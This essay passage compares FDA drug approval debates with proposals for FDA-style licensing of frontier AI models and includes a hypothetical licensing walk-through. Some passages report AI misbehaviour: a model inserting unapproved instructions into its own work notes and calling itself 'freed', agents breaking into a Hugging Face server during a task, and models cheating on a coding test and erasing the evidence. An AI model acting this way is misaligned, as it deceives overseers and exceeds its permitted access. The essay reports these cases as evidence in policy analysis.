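| Publication of a trial in Hong Kong, 2014 | 4 |

The six years that Drum cited in the FDA's defence are hard to justify. The agency's median review in this period took less than a year, and at least two of the six years passed before the FDA decided that it could do without another randomised trial. It is harder to say who was responsible for the ten years before the application, since the agency had nothing to review.

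In his reply, Alexander conceded that five to ten years was a fairer figure than twenty. He also agreed that the FDA's staff had behaved well, but said this didn't justify the system. He asked readers to imagine a "False Data Administration" that must approve every news story, which takes ten years and costs $100 million. A reporter who discovers lead in a city's water spends years looking for someone to fund her application. The censors give her good advice and eventually approve the story, and she thanks them in a speech. Meanwhile, children have drunk the contaminated water for ten years because of the approval rule, even though everyone at the agency did their job well.

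The analogy explains how Gura could be grateful to the FDA while Alexander was furious with it. It works less well as an argument for changing the rule, because the reporter already has her measurements, while Gura's team started with only mouse results and a few recoveries, and most drugs that look good at that stage fail.

Alexander makes a better argument about discovery. The Omegaven discovery depended on four people in one hospital who were willing to try something odd: a nutritionist with European contacts, a pharmacist, a mouse researcher and a surgeon. Alexander supposes that each had a 10% chance of being there and acting, which gives a combined chance of one in 10,000. If paperwork deters half of such people at every step, the chance falls to a sixteenth of that. The numbers are invented, and in this case the first permission took only two days, but paperwork could prevent other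 discoveries in the same way without anyone ever hearing about them.

The number of infants affected is also in dispute. Alexander first wrote of a few hundred cases nationwide, and later of "hundreds to thousands" of preventable deaths. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, who remembered an earlier figure in the tens of thousands, guessed that the missing approval affected fewer than 1,000 patients a year and probably fewer than 100. None of these figures comes with a calculation. If 300 infants a year were candidates for the fluid, that makes 4,200 between 2004 and 2018. Some never developed liver disease, some survived it on the old fluid, and others got Omegaven by special permission. Drum says many hospitals were using Omegaven by 2012. Hundreds of deaths are plausible on these assumptions, but several thousand would mean that most of the infants died.

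In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Aducanumab*, Alexander admitted that he had written in anger, from half-remembered stories he hadn't checked. One reader had complained that his whole attack depended on this example being typical. The complaint is fair, because a single case chosen because it was so bad can't show how often this happens. The case does show that a premarket approval rule can keep a good treatment from children even when the regulator is helpful.

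### Too strict and too lax at once

The fish oil story came from Astral Codex Ten's *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, an essay about a drug that many people thought the FDA should have refused. Aducanumab clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, but the evidence that it slows the disease was very poor. Biogen, its maker, had halted the trials because they looked futile, and the FDA's advisers opposed approval. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021. The drug was priced at about $56,000 per patient per year, and a biology blogger whom Alexander quotes calculated that it would cost about $100 billion a year if 30% of America's six million Alzheimer's patients took it.

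An article in The Atlantic described this as a sign that standards had been slipping since the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the FDA began to approve AIDS drugs faster. A 1992 programme let it approve some drugs based on indirect measures such as blood counts. Alexander replied that the faster routes had also let through the AIDS drugs and the Covid vaccines. He guessed that getting the AIDS drugs out even a few years earlier had prevented a hundred thousand deaths, and that the vaccines had prevented a few hundred thousand more. He thought this far outweighed the harm of occasionally approving a drug that didn't work.

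Alexander also claimed that Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat had found the FDA much too conservative overall. A reader pointed out that their paper looked only at the thirty leading causes of early death, so most of the diseases in it were severe ones, for which a looser standard is best. Alexander accepted the correction. The paper still supports his argument for deadly diseases, but not for the rest of medicine.

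Alexander uses the police to explain how an agency can be too strict and too lax at the same time. He once reported a patient who had threatened to kill a relative. The officers knocked on the patient's door, got no answer and closed the case. Other officers break down doors over marijuana and shoot people. Making the police more or less aggressive would fix one of these problems but worsen the other, so Alexander prefers to say that the police are bad at their job. He thinks the same of the FDA, though if he could change only how strict it is, he would make it as lenient as possible.

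Alexander's point adds to the economists' account of wrongful approval and wrongful delay. The trade-off between them holds for a single yes-or-no decision based on fixed evidence. If the decision could be split up, a regulator could reduce both errors. Aducanumab is a good test, because Montazerhodjat and Lo's reasoning favours a loose standard for a terrible disease without good treatments. Alexander was bothered most that once the FDA allowed the drug, other people would have to pay for it.

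Alexander does not blame the staff for this. Like the economists, he thinks they are responding sensibly to the way they get blamed. He says the politicians who write the FDA's mandate face the same pressure, and compares them with politicians who can't end the war on terror because a single bombing would ruin them. If he is right, replacing the commissioner would change little. He also thinks officials fear that one harmful vaccine would turn the public against all the others, and he has some sympathy with that fear.

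### The Covid testing decision

Alexander's angriest passages are about Covid tests. By his account, several American laboratories had a working test before the virus arrived in the country. When the government declared a public health emergency in early 2020, the laboratories needed FDA permission to use their tests. At first all samples had to go to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and results took days. The FDA then offered emergency approval but asked laboratories to check their tests against many samples of the virus, which few could get.

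Next, the FDA approved a kit that the CDC could send to other laboratories. The kit had a faulty component that made every result positive. Laboratories could easily have replaced the component, but the repaired kit would no longer have been approved. Their association asked the head of the FDA to let its members use their own tests, and he replied by warning that false results can do harm. In Seattle in February, Helen Chu tested samples from a flu study and found the coronavirus, but she had to stop because the FDA hadn't approved her laboratory for that test.

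By 1 March the United States had run 459 tests and South Korea had run 65,000, about 900 times as many per person.

Alexander says the delay killed thousands of people, but he doesn't show how he reached that estimate. The toll depends on whether Americans would have traced and isolated cases as the South Koreans did, which requires far more than tests. The faulty kit was also the CDC's mistake. A reader of Astral Codex Ten put most of the blame on the White House for dismantling a unit that could have forced the two agencies to work together. Even so, the approval rule turned one bad component into a national failure, because without the rule laboratories would have used tests they already had. A blogger who criticised other parts of the essay agreed that the FDA had been far too slow on Covid.

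The complaint about vaccines is weaker. Alexander was indignant that the FDA still had not fully approved any Covid vaccine in August 2021, but Americans had been getting the vaccines under emergency authorisation for months. Another reader doubted that earlier authorisation would have saved much time, because deliveries started small and grew slowly, which suggests that manufacturing capacity was limiting supply.

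### What should replace the present rule?

The mildest reform would let Americans buy a drug once a trusted foreign regulator has approved it. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has promoted the idea for years, according to a reader of Astral Codex Ten. Under this reform, Gura would not have needed import forms. It could also have let in thalidomide in 1960, which dozens of countries allowed, but European regulators demand much more evidence now than they did then. The reform would do little for cancer drugs, because the FDA usually decides on them before its European counterpart does.

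Alexander's own proposal in 2021 was to "unbundle" FDA approval. At present, he argued, a single decision makes it legal for doctors to prescribe a drug, obliges insurers to pay for it, and stakes the agency's reputation on it. He suggested a star rating that would separate these effects:

| Rating | What the evidence shows | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| One star | The drug seems roughly safe, and the laboratory rats survived | No new right suggested |
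| Two stars | It is almost certainly safe, but nobody knows if it works | Leading specialists may prescribe it |
| Three stars | There is weak, disputed evidence that it works | Any doctor may prescribe it |
| Four stars | Scientists agree that it works | The company may advertise it |
| Five stars | There is almost no room for doubt | Insurers must pay for it |

He thought aducanumab probably deserved three stars, so doctors could have prescribed it without anyone having to cover the cost.

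Readers found problems with this. Several said that insurers already refuse to cover some approved drugs. One reported that Medicare would not pay for an approved weight-loss drug under any circumstances, and another that his insurer kept switching his insulin. Most Americans also get their insurance through an employer and can't shop around for a plan with better drug coverage.

The most serious objection, from a reader of Econlib, is that patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when they can just take the drug. If three stars are enough to sell a drug, some drugs will never be tested well enough to earn a fourth. The proposal does give companies a reason to continue testing, because they need a fourth star to advertise and a fifth to make insurers pay, but it is unknown whether that would be enough.

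Some readers wanted to go further and have the FDA rule only on safety, leaving others to judge whether a drug works. This would roughly restore the law from before 1962. Others wanted the agency's rulings on effectiveness, or all of its rulings, to be advisory. One reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed modelling the FDA on UL, a private company that certifies the safety of electrical goods. Manufacturers would seek the FDA's seal because customers trusted it, and patients would be free to ignore it.

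Alexander's own examples suggest that FDA approval would keep much of its influence if it were only advisory. Doxepin, an old antidepressant, also works as a sleeping pill. He says the 10 mg pill costs about $10 a month, while a 6 mg pill sold as Silenor costs about $250 because the FDA has approved that brand for sleep. *A deeper look at doxepin and the FDA*, a LessWrong post, gives a smaller gap, with Silenor at $100 or more a month. Silenor still sells even though doctors have been free to prescribe the cheaper version for sleep since 1969.

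An earlier post on Slate Star Codex uses prescription fish oil to explain why. A doctor who recommends an ordinary supplement has no official backing if the patient sues, so the approved brand sells even when the supplement contains the same chemical. Doctors, insurers and courts rely on the FDA's judgment, and would probably continue to even if the law no longer required them to.

### Alexander and Maxwell Tabarrok on abolition

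Alexander does not want to abolish the FDA outright. In 2021 he said he would be content if the agency did no worse than an average person, and that he would give it many chances to reform first. In 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"*, he argued that full abolition would have "domino effects" throughout healthcare. In one of his examples, an insurance policy covers BadCorp's $50 Alzheimer's drug but not GoodCorp's $10,000 one. Few customers would check, because people who don't have Alzheimer's don't study the coverage for it. Anyone who did check would find many convincing fake studies in BadCorp's favour. Alexander could imagine private institutions that would solve this problem, but he noted that none had done so for dietary supplements, which companies can sell without approval. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Regulatory Capture the FDA* (2023) accepted his conclusion that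 abolition would be more trouble than it was worth.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA*, replied that the objections to abolition were not strong enough to justify settling for Alexander's more limited plan. As Tabarrok described it, the plan would leave the FDA's structure and authority almost unchanged but widen the categories of supplements and experimental drugs, so that fewer drugs would be illegal and the insurance system could carry on as before. He argued that in a freer system some patients would take bad drugs but others would get good ones sooner, and he complained that Alexander never tried to measure which effect was larger.

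Tabarrok began his own count with thalidomide, which injured roughly 10,000 children and which he treated as the worst disaster medicines have caused. This is a sensible way to show that delay can do more harm than even a catastrophe. But it is a poor estimate of the harm abolition would do, because it leaves out patients who would take a useless drug while a good one exists, a less visible harm that worried Alexander.

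*Surgery Works Well Without the FDA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for abolition by pointing to surgery, which already does without premarket approval. Patients can't judge an operation any better than they can judge a pill, yet surgeons develop and improve methods without waiting fifteen years for permission. A reader replied that surgery is a bad comparison and that a second thalidomide could have catastrophic effects well beyond the patients it injured. The scale also differs, because a surgeon with a bad new method harms patients one at a time and can stop when they do badly, while a company can sell a bad pill to millions of people before anyone notices the pattern.

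## What would an FDA-style licence for an AI model require?

A software company can reach even more people than a drug company, and sooner. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022. Javorsky cites that figure and asks how anyone would recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Worries like hers lie behind proposals for a licensing regime, under which a developer would need a regulator's permission to release a frontier model and, in some versions, to train one.

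### Which models would need a licence?

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt published *An FDA for Algorithms*, which is about algorithms in general. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, he compares complex drugs to black-box algorithms, which are programs that produce results in ways people can't follow. He notes that the FDA met steep resistance at every stage of its growth but still became a fixture of American government. He hoped a new agency could learn from the FDA's crises instead of repeating them.

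Tutt's agency would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm. Makers of the most dangerous kinds would have to prove them safe and effective in trials before selling them, and the agency could limit what customers used them for. His proposal therefore included the 1962 efficacy requirement for drugs as well as the 1938 safety rule.

Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell made a similar suggestion in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. They thought most code needed no close oversight, so the regulator would need trigger points for deciding when to review a program and how thoroughly. They modelled this on the FDA, which has strong power over medicines and weak power over nutritional supplements.

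Sorting by danger works reasonably well for a program with one job, such as steering a car. A general-purpose model has many uses, and most proposals since 2023 would license the model itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposes rules for frontier models, which it defines as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

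In *Safe before Sale* (2023), Merlin Stein, a researcher at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They avoided the word "frontier" because, as Stein explained to Hendrix (2023) in *An FDA for AI?*, the frontier keeps moving, so nobody can define it. A law that covered only the most capable models of the day would stop covering a dangerous model once better ones appeared. If the law instead set a fixed level of capability, it would cover more companies every year as that level became cheaper to reach.

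### The nuclear regulator and the FDA at the 2023 hearing

Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, reports that senators and witnesses at a May 2023 Senate hearing cited the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as patterns for an AI regulator. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the commission "a great analogy".

The nuclear regulator licenses a company to build and run a plant, so it is involved before construction starts, and the company needs the licence for as long as the plant operates. The FDA mainly controls the sale of finished products. A nuclear-style regulator for AI would license the developer and the training run, while a drug-style regulator would mostly control release.

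Under Altman's plan, which the AI Now Institute quotes, a new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, much as the nuclear regulator can. A model would also have to pass set tests before release, as a drug must. The tests would check for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would check whether the model met the standards.

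Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, was the witness who asked for something like the FDA. He wanted a safety review before a company offered a product to, say, 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them.

Altman later turned against compulsory approval, telling another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, from October 2026, lists him among the executives who had recently spoken of a need for some form of AI regulation, but that is a much weaker position than his in 2023.

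Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that held the 2023 hearing, published a framework for a law that September. Mangu-Ward, who opposes it, says it includes a new agency, licensing requirements and greater liability for developers. A company would need a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, it would have to maintain programmes for managing risks, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents, so this plan too is closer to nuclear licensing than to drug approval. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models before release.

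### What would the developer have to prove?

Anderljung and colleagues treat a licence as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. The standards would require a developer to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. A regulator could enforce them by punishing companies that ignored them. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, Anderljung and colleagues call a licence a more preventative approach. Companies would need one to deploy a frontier model widely and "potentially" to develop it. They point out that airlines, power companies, drug makers and banks already need permission to operate, and cite a January 2022 American poll in which 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does.

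Stein and Dunlop studied the FDA's working methods more closely, and spoke to about 20 experts, including some from companies that the agency oversees. In their interview with Hendrix they named five features that they would copy:

- The regulator looks harder at products that are newer or riskier.
- It deals directly with the developer throughout the product's life.
- It has wide access to information, which Stein said makes some companies partly afraid of it.
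- The developer has to prove its case, which goes further than a duty to disclose.
- The regulator weighs safety against effectiveness and innovation.

Their closest comparison for risk is with medical devices rather than drugs. Stein likened some present or future foundation models to Class III devices, the FDA's category for the riskiest equipment, such as pacemakers.

Dunlop thought the burden of proof was the most useful lesson. Britain's AI Safety Institute had been promised early access to foundation models, but its own staff had to find any problems. He wanted developers to show the regulator that a model was safe. Javorsky made the same complaint and added that the institute had no legal power to audit anyone. In her plan, the regulator would have full access to the model and could audit a developer as the FDA audits data and factories.

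Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize and left Google in 2023, supported the idea in October 2026. On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* he said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, which takes "about $1 billion worth of work". According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he called that process "the very least we should have for AI". Hinton estimates a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Financial Express notes that he calls this a personal estimate, not the result of a detailed analysis.

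He was more specific in an interview with The Guardian, which Libnanews dates to 3 November. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as asking for "very good statistical evidence", presented to an independent authority, that a model "does more good than harm". He also compared the big technology companies' preferred approach of releasing first and facing lawsuits later to how governments treated thalidomide.

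Hinton asked in October for safety alone, which is a different standard from doing more good than harm. A model that did almost nothing would pass a pure safety test, but a regulator that weighs good against harm would reject it. That regulator could approve an extremely useful model with a small chance of causing a disaster, even though the model might fail a pure safety test. The FDA already weighs good against harm when it approves cancer drugs that make patients very ill. This is much harder when the possible harm is human extinction, because the regulator must compare an ordinary benefit, such as faster office work, with a loss that nobody has ever observed. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have examined how far drug-style trials could supply evidence for this comparison.

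### Who would decide, and what would follow release?

Most of the proposals call for a new national agency. Stein and Dunlop would have a central body review foundation models and existing regulators approve the products built on them. A hospital regulator, for example, would still judge a diagnostic tool even if the central body had cleared the model inside it. Stein told Hendrix that the central body would need far fewer than the FDA's 18,000 staff.

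He also suggested that countries with similar standards should accept one another's approvals, and said that this happens in medicine. The United States doesn't do this for new drugs, though Alexander Tabarrok argues that it should.

The authority Hinton proposes could be national or international. Tom's Guide describes a federal agency and Libnanews an international one. In the quotes, he mentions the American FDA only as a template. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global AI containment body, so he does support some form of international control.

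Javorsky would make developers report safety problems that testing missed and that appear after release, as drug companies report side effects. Stein and Dunlop want the same. Dunlop would also have outsiders flag problems, since criminals who make fake videos will not label them as fake. Neither method can undo the release of an open model, because anyone can download and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Javorsky concedes that such models would be nearly impossible to regulate, but she considers this less of a problem because only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. That helps only if the law stops those companies from publishing a dangerous model.

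| Proposal | What triggers review | What the developer must show | Who decides | Training or release? | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt, 2017 | An algorithm's complexity and potential for harm | Safety and effectiveness, in trials | New federal agency | Release | Limits on use |
| Altman, 2023 | Capabilities above a set scale | No dangerous abilities beyond set limits | New agency, with independent auditors | Both | Agency can withdraw the licence |
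| Marcus, 2023 | Plans for very wide use | Safety | Reviewers like the FDA's | Release | Monitoring and recall |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models and risky uses | Risk management and testing programmes | Independent oversight body | Company needs a licence to develop; tests come before release | Incident reports and liability |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Frontier models that could threaten public safety | Compliance with safety standards | Government regulator | Release, possibly training | Continued monitoring |
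| Stein and Dunlop, 2023 | A foundation model's risk and novelty | Safety and effectiveness | Central body, plus existing regulators for products | Oversight from development on, approval before release | Incident reports |
| Javorsky, 2024 | Frontier systems | Safety | Agency with audit powers | Release, with reports of incidents during development | Incident reports |
| Hinton, 2026 | New models | More good than harm | Independent authority | Release | Left open |

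In Stein and Dunlop's interview with Hendrix, Stein cited an estimate by The Future Society, a nonprofit, that European rules for the riskiest general-purpose models would cost developers less than 2%, though he did not say of what. He acknowledged that those rules are lighter than the ones he wants, so the figure is at best a lower limit. In response to the fear of monopoly, Dunlop said a large training run might already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps out small companies with or without a licence. He suggested lower fees and extra help for small firms, as the European drug regulator offers.

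### An imaginary model under the strictest rules

No single proposal contains all of the strictest requirements. Suppose a legislature combined them, and a company wanted to build Heron, a model more capable than any it had made before.

The company first asks for permission to train Heron. It tells the regulator how much computing power it will use, what abilities it expects the model to have and how it will keep thieves from copying it. The regulator may refuse. Drug law has no real equivalent, because a company can generally make a new chemical in its laboratory without asking the FDA and needs permission only to give it to people.

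While Heron trains, the regulator's staff have access to it, and the company must report anything alarming. That would include behaviour OpenAI saw in 2026, when an unreleased model sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into notes summarising its own work and wrote in one note that it was "freed" and answered to no one, according to Entrepreneur. OpenAI described the behaviour as extremely rare, and later decided on its own to hold the model back. Under the strict rules, the regulator would make that decision.

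Testers would next check Heron for dangerous abilities. The standard might be that Heron escapes from a sealed computer in fewer than one in 100 attempts, even when expert testers encourage it. A run of 100 attempts without an escape would not show that Heron meets this standard, because a model with a true escape rate of 1% would produce the same result more than a third of the time. The testers would need about 300 attempts without an escape to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. Either result would apply only to the kinds of attempt they thought of.

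If Heron fails, the company retrains it and the tests start again, since the new version may behave differently. If it passes, the company gives it to a limited group of users, roughly as a drug company would in a clinical trial. Dunlop suggests early access for researchers, and Stein would use a "sandbox", a controlled setting where officials can study a model closely before release. To meet Hinton's standard, the company also has to measure benefits, perhaps by comparing hospitals that use Heron with similar ones that don't.

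The regulator then weighs the evidence and decides whether to grant the licence. The strictest AI licence would follow the 1962 drug law, which requires the regulator's explicit approval before a drug can be sold. A slow regulator could therefore keep Heron off the market without finding anything wrong with it.

An approval also has to specify what it covers. Libnanews points out that a model that operates software can do things a text-only model cannot, and that companies can give a model new tools after release. If Heron's maker later wants to let the model control a web browser, the company needs a new review, unless the regulator has agreed in advance to that type of change. The FDA has a procedure for agreeing to changes in advance for medical devices. Customers are harder to control because they will find uses that nobody tested, as doctors do with drugs.

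After release, the company and its users report incidents, and the regulator can restrict Heron or withdraw the licence. Withdrawal works if Heron runs only on the company's computers, where the company can switch it off.

### How a licence differs from a pause

A licensing system approves each model once its developer has met the standard, while a pause stops a whole class of models at once, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The 2023 open letter from Javorsky's institute asked for a six-month pause on larger frontier systems. The letter had nearly 34,000 signatures by the time of her essay.

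In 2023, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and overlap heavily with the rationalists, argued online about the difference between a general pause and an FDA-style licence. One participant thought that developers under a pause would have to prove that AI in the abstract can be safe, while under an "FDA for new AIs" they would have to prove that their own model is, and preferred specific rules for that reason. Another replied that some technologies are dangerous as a class. Countries don't negotiate a separate treaty for each nuclear bomb design, and this participant thought enormous neural networks that nobody understands should be treated the same way.

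A third participant thought the disagreement was mostly about words. Any real pause would probably let a developer go ahead after proving its model safe. A ban with exceptions for safe models and a rule that every model needs approval both bar developers from proceeding until someone has reviewed the evidence.

This is right about the law but misses a practical difference. A licensing regulator has to say what evidence would be good enough, and a company that produces it can expect approval. Those who impose a pause can decide that later. If nobody knows how to test a model for the danger in question, the regulator would have to either refuse every application, which would amount to a pause, or be less honest and approve models based on tests that don't measure that danger.

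The same people disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. The first participant argued that societies have normally allowed new technologies and regulated them after seeing the harm, as with leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT. Drug makers did not have to prove safety until 1938. The participant doubted that OpenAI should have to prove GPT-5, its next major model, safe before releasing it. Opponents replied that builders and toy makers now have to show that their products are safe. The first participant pointed out that those rules came after decades of experience.

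One of them suggested that critics should first have to show that AI as such could be dangerous, and that each developer should then have to show that its own model is not. This is a sensible way to justify a licence for AI without demanding one for every invention. It doesn't specify how strong the critics' case has to be, and the first participant thought the evidence so far was too theoretical.

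A licence that covers only release also leaves a gap that a pause on development would close. Financial Express reports that in 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into a server belonging to the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task for OpenAI. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so a rule about releasing models to the public would not have stopped them. Only the proposals that also apply to development would cover such a case.

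Javorsky's institute has since asked for more than a licence. In October 2025 it organised a statement, which Hinton signed, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. Hinton's 2026 FDA-style proposal would let companies release models one at a time, but this is compatible with the ban if he wants a licence for ordinary frontier models and a ban on anything far beyond them.

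### Which proposers had criticised the FDA?

Of the people behind these plans, Javorsky comes closest to both opposing the FDA's drug approval system and proposing a similar one for AI. She criticises drug regulators for their caution and notes that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She also complains that the system encourages companies to copy existing drugs and prices out the small firms where breakthroughs often start. She wants an AI regulator that avoids these faults, but its officials would have the same reasons to be cautious.

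Her defence of the FDA is weaker than her criticism. She credits its rules for American dominance in biotechnology, citing the country's share of nearly 59% of the industry's global value in 2021. High drug prices and plentiful investment could explain much of that. She also says a new drug must be at least as good as existing treatments, but American law requires evidence that the drug works, which a company can often supply by showing that it beats a placebo.

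Javorsky's argument about competition is better. She takes it from Scott Alexander, the FDA's best-known rationalist critic, whose essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes situations in which every competitor does something harmful because anyone who stopped would lose to the rest. Javorsky thinks drug makers were in that position before the FDA, since a company that paid for proper safety tests would have had higher costs than its rivals. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage, and she expects a licence to do the same for AI companies racing each other.

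Stein and Dunlop admire the FDA with reservations. Stein told Hendrix that the agency's methods work mainly for risks that show up in clinical trials, and that it may lack independence in specialised fields where it works closely with industry. Neither Stein nor Dunlop argued that the FDA kills more people than it saves. Tutt praised its record. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned drug manufacturing as one example among several, and Altman preferred the nuclear comparison. Hinton would copy the system partly because it requires a billion dollars of work, which economists count as a cost.

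Most of these people therefore had no contradiction to explain. Alexander, Yudkowsky and other rationalists who had attacked the FDA would be contradicting themselves if they also wanted AI models to need government approval, but none of them wrote the plans described here.

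## How can someone oppose the FDA and favour licensing AI?

A libertarian contributor to LessWrong wrote a short explanation for people puzzled that critics of government want it to restrain AI. It says that libertarians dislike regulation for different reasons. Some think the state has no right to overrule people's choices, and this objection applies to AI too. Others judge regulation by its results, and object because most rules make it more expensive to run a business or do research, which slows technology and economic growth that are usually good. The contributor argues that this second group has no reason to protect a technology that seems likely to kill everyone within a few decades.

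The rationalists' case against the FDA is practical in this way. Alexander and Yudkowsky object to slow approval because many of the drugs awaiting it would save lives. They could still want to delay a product that were more likely to end humanity than to cure anyone, without changing their minds about drugs.

The contributor thinks regulation would only buy time for research on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. On this view, compulsory tests probably wouldn't catch a dangerous superintelligence and officials won't settle what an AI ought to value, so the delay matters more than the quality of the review.

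The argument therefore depends on regulation being reliably slow. The contributor thinks it is, because government is "not a malicious genie" and its failures take familiar forms. Alexander made the same point in an October 2023 essay, also released as audio (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2023). He wrote that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", stopping good things along with bad ones. His examples were the FDA, San Francisco's housing rules and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He credited the Commission with preventing any major accident since 1975 by preventing any new plants. He overstated both claims, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and plants already under construction kept opening through the 1980s.

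This is harder to rely on because Alexander himself complains that the FDA is both too strict and too lax. The FDA's approval of aducanumab mainly cost money. But if an AI agency wrongly approved a model that could kill everyone, that one approval would cancel the benefit of all its refusals.

The LessWrong contributor argues that if disaster is nearly certain anyway, asking government to regulate AI could be worthwhile even if it made things worse nine times out of ten, because most of the futures it spoiled were already doomed. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving without regulation. If regulation destroys that chance nine times out of ten but raises it to 20% the tenth time, the average chance of survival doubles to 2%. A similar gamble looks poor to someone who thinks the chance is already 80%. If regulation lowers that to 75% nine times out of ten and raises it to 100% the tenth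 time, the average falls to 77.5%.

A commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, another LessWrong post, defended regulation this way, saying that worlds without it are "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that he distrusts arguments of this form. He also thought supporters of AI rules had hardly considered how regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, might increase the danger.

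The libertarian contributor found that libertarians who want AI rules tend to be more pessimistic than other people who want them. One reader explained this as a selection effect: libertarians start out hostile to regulation, so only the very pessimistic ones come to support it. Most FDA critics who are worried about AI but don't think doom is nearly certain would need another reason to support licensing it.

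### Harm to people who never chose the product

One answer, which Yudkowsky gives in his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, is to regulate dangerous products according to how far the danger reaches. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it might kill people nearby, as cigarette smoke can, he would let cities and countries try different laws and let people choose where to live. If it might kill people on the other side of the planet, he wants treaties. He puts superintelligence in the last group, whereas most drugs would go in the first.

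The argument also works for people who don't expect extinction. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball calls himself a classical liberal and says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including pauses and bans. He makes an exception for catastrophes that people could cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, though he is sceptical that AI itself will turn on humanity.

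Ball's economic reason is that no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. He imagines an attacker who uses a model made by Anthropic, a leading AI company, to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, so lawsuits would bankrupt it long before they compensated the victims. The company therefore has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond its own value. The threat of a lawsuit deters a drug company that might injure a few thousand customers much more effectively.

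He also argues that the state will get involved whether libertarians like it or not. He expects national security officials to try to take control of frontier models and keep the technology from the public once they understand what it can do. He would rather define a narrow role for government now, with private institutions between it and the AI companies. *Ninety-five theses on AI* similarly argues that a person can doubt the usefulness of most AI regulation and still want oversight of the companies at the frontier. It recommends identifying those companies by how much computing power they use to train a model, because rules about particular uses often cover far more of the economy.

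However, the risks of drugs are not always limited to the customers who accept them, because some drugs also affect people who don't take them. Thalidomide injured children whose mothers took it while pregnant. Vaccines slow the spread of disease, which protects people who never receive them. Careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which then infect other patients.

These cases don't all support the FDA. The vaccine case makes its delays look worse, because they also harm people who would never have taken the vaccine. Antibiotics do need control, but mostly over how doctors prescribe them in the years after approval. Thalidomide is the hardest of the three for a libertarian to answer, since no pregnant woman in 1960 could have known what risk she was taking. Yudkowsky's default covers only customers "who know what they're getting into". If Kapczynski is right that companies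 run good trials largely because the law requires it, the FDA is often the reason patients know what they are getting into.

The possible harms still differ greatly in scale. Thalidomide could harm people who took it and the children they were carrying, while a superintelligence could harm people who had never heard of the company that built it. But that difference doesn't support a licence that applies only in America. Yudkowsky points out that if Iceland alone allowed the most advanced data centres, a superintelligence built there could kill people everywhere. By his own scheme, a national agency modelled on the FDA would have too small a jurisdiction.

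Drug-style testing is also harder when harm can spread beyond the people who agreed to the risk. In a drug trial, those volunteers are nearly always the only people who bear it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list the possibility that AI risks may spread as one reason why FDA-style approval may suit frontier models badly.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The FDA could seize the elixir of 1937, and the maker of practolol could withdraw the drug. Both actions came too late for the people already dead or injured, but doctors learned from each disaster and later patients were safer.

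Yudkowsky thinks engineering depends on this sort of learning, and that with superintelligence "you don't necessarily get unlimited retries". Safety methods that work on weaker systems might fail on much more capable ones. The builders might not find out in time, because a superhuman AI could conceal its plans until it was ready to act. He notes that the latest models can usually detect when they are being tested, and that some have cheated on a programming test and then removed the evidence.

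Klein and Alexander Tabarrok argue that wrongful drug approvals tend to correct themselves while wrongful delays do not. The possibility of extinction reverses this argument for AI. If a wrongly approved AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to complain or sue, so the mistake would be permanent. A regulator could end a wrongful delay at any time, though that would not bring back the people who died because of it.

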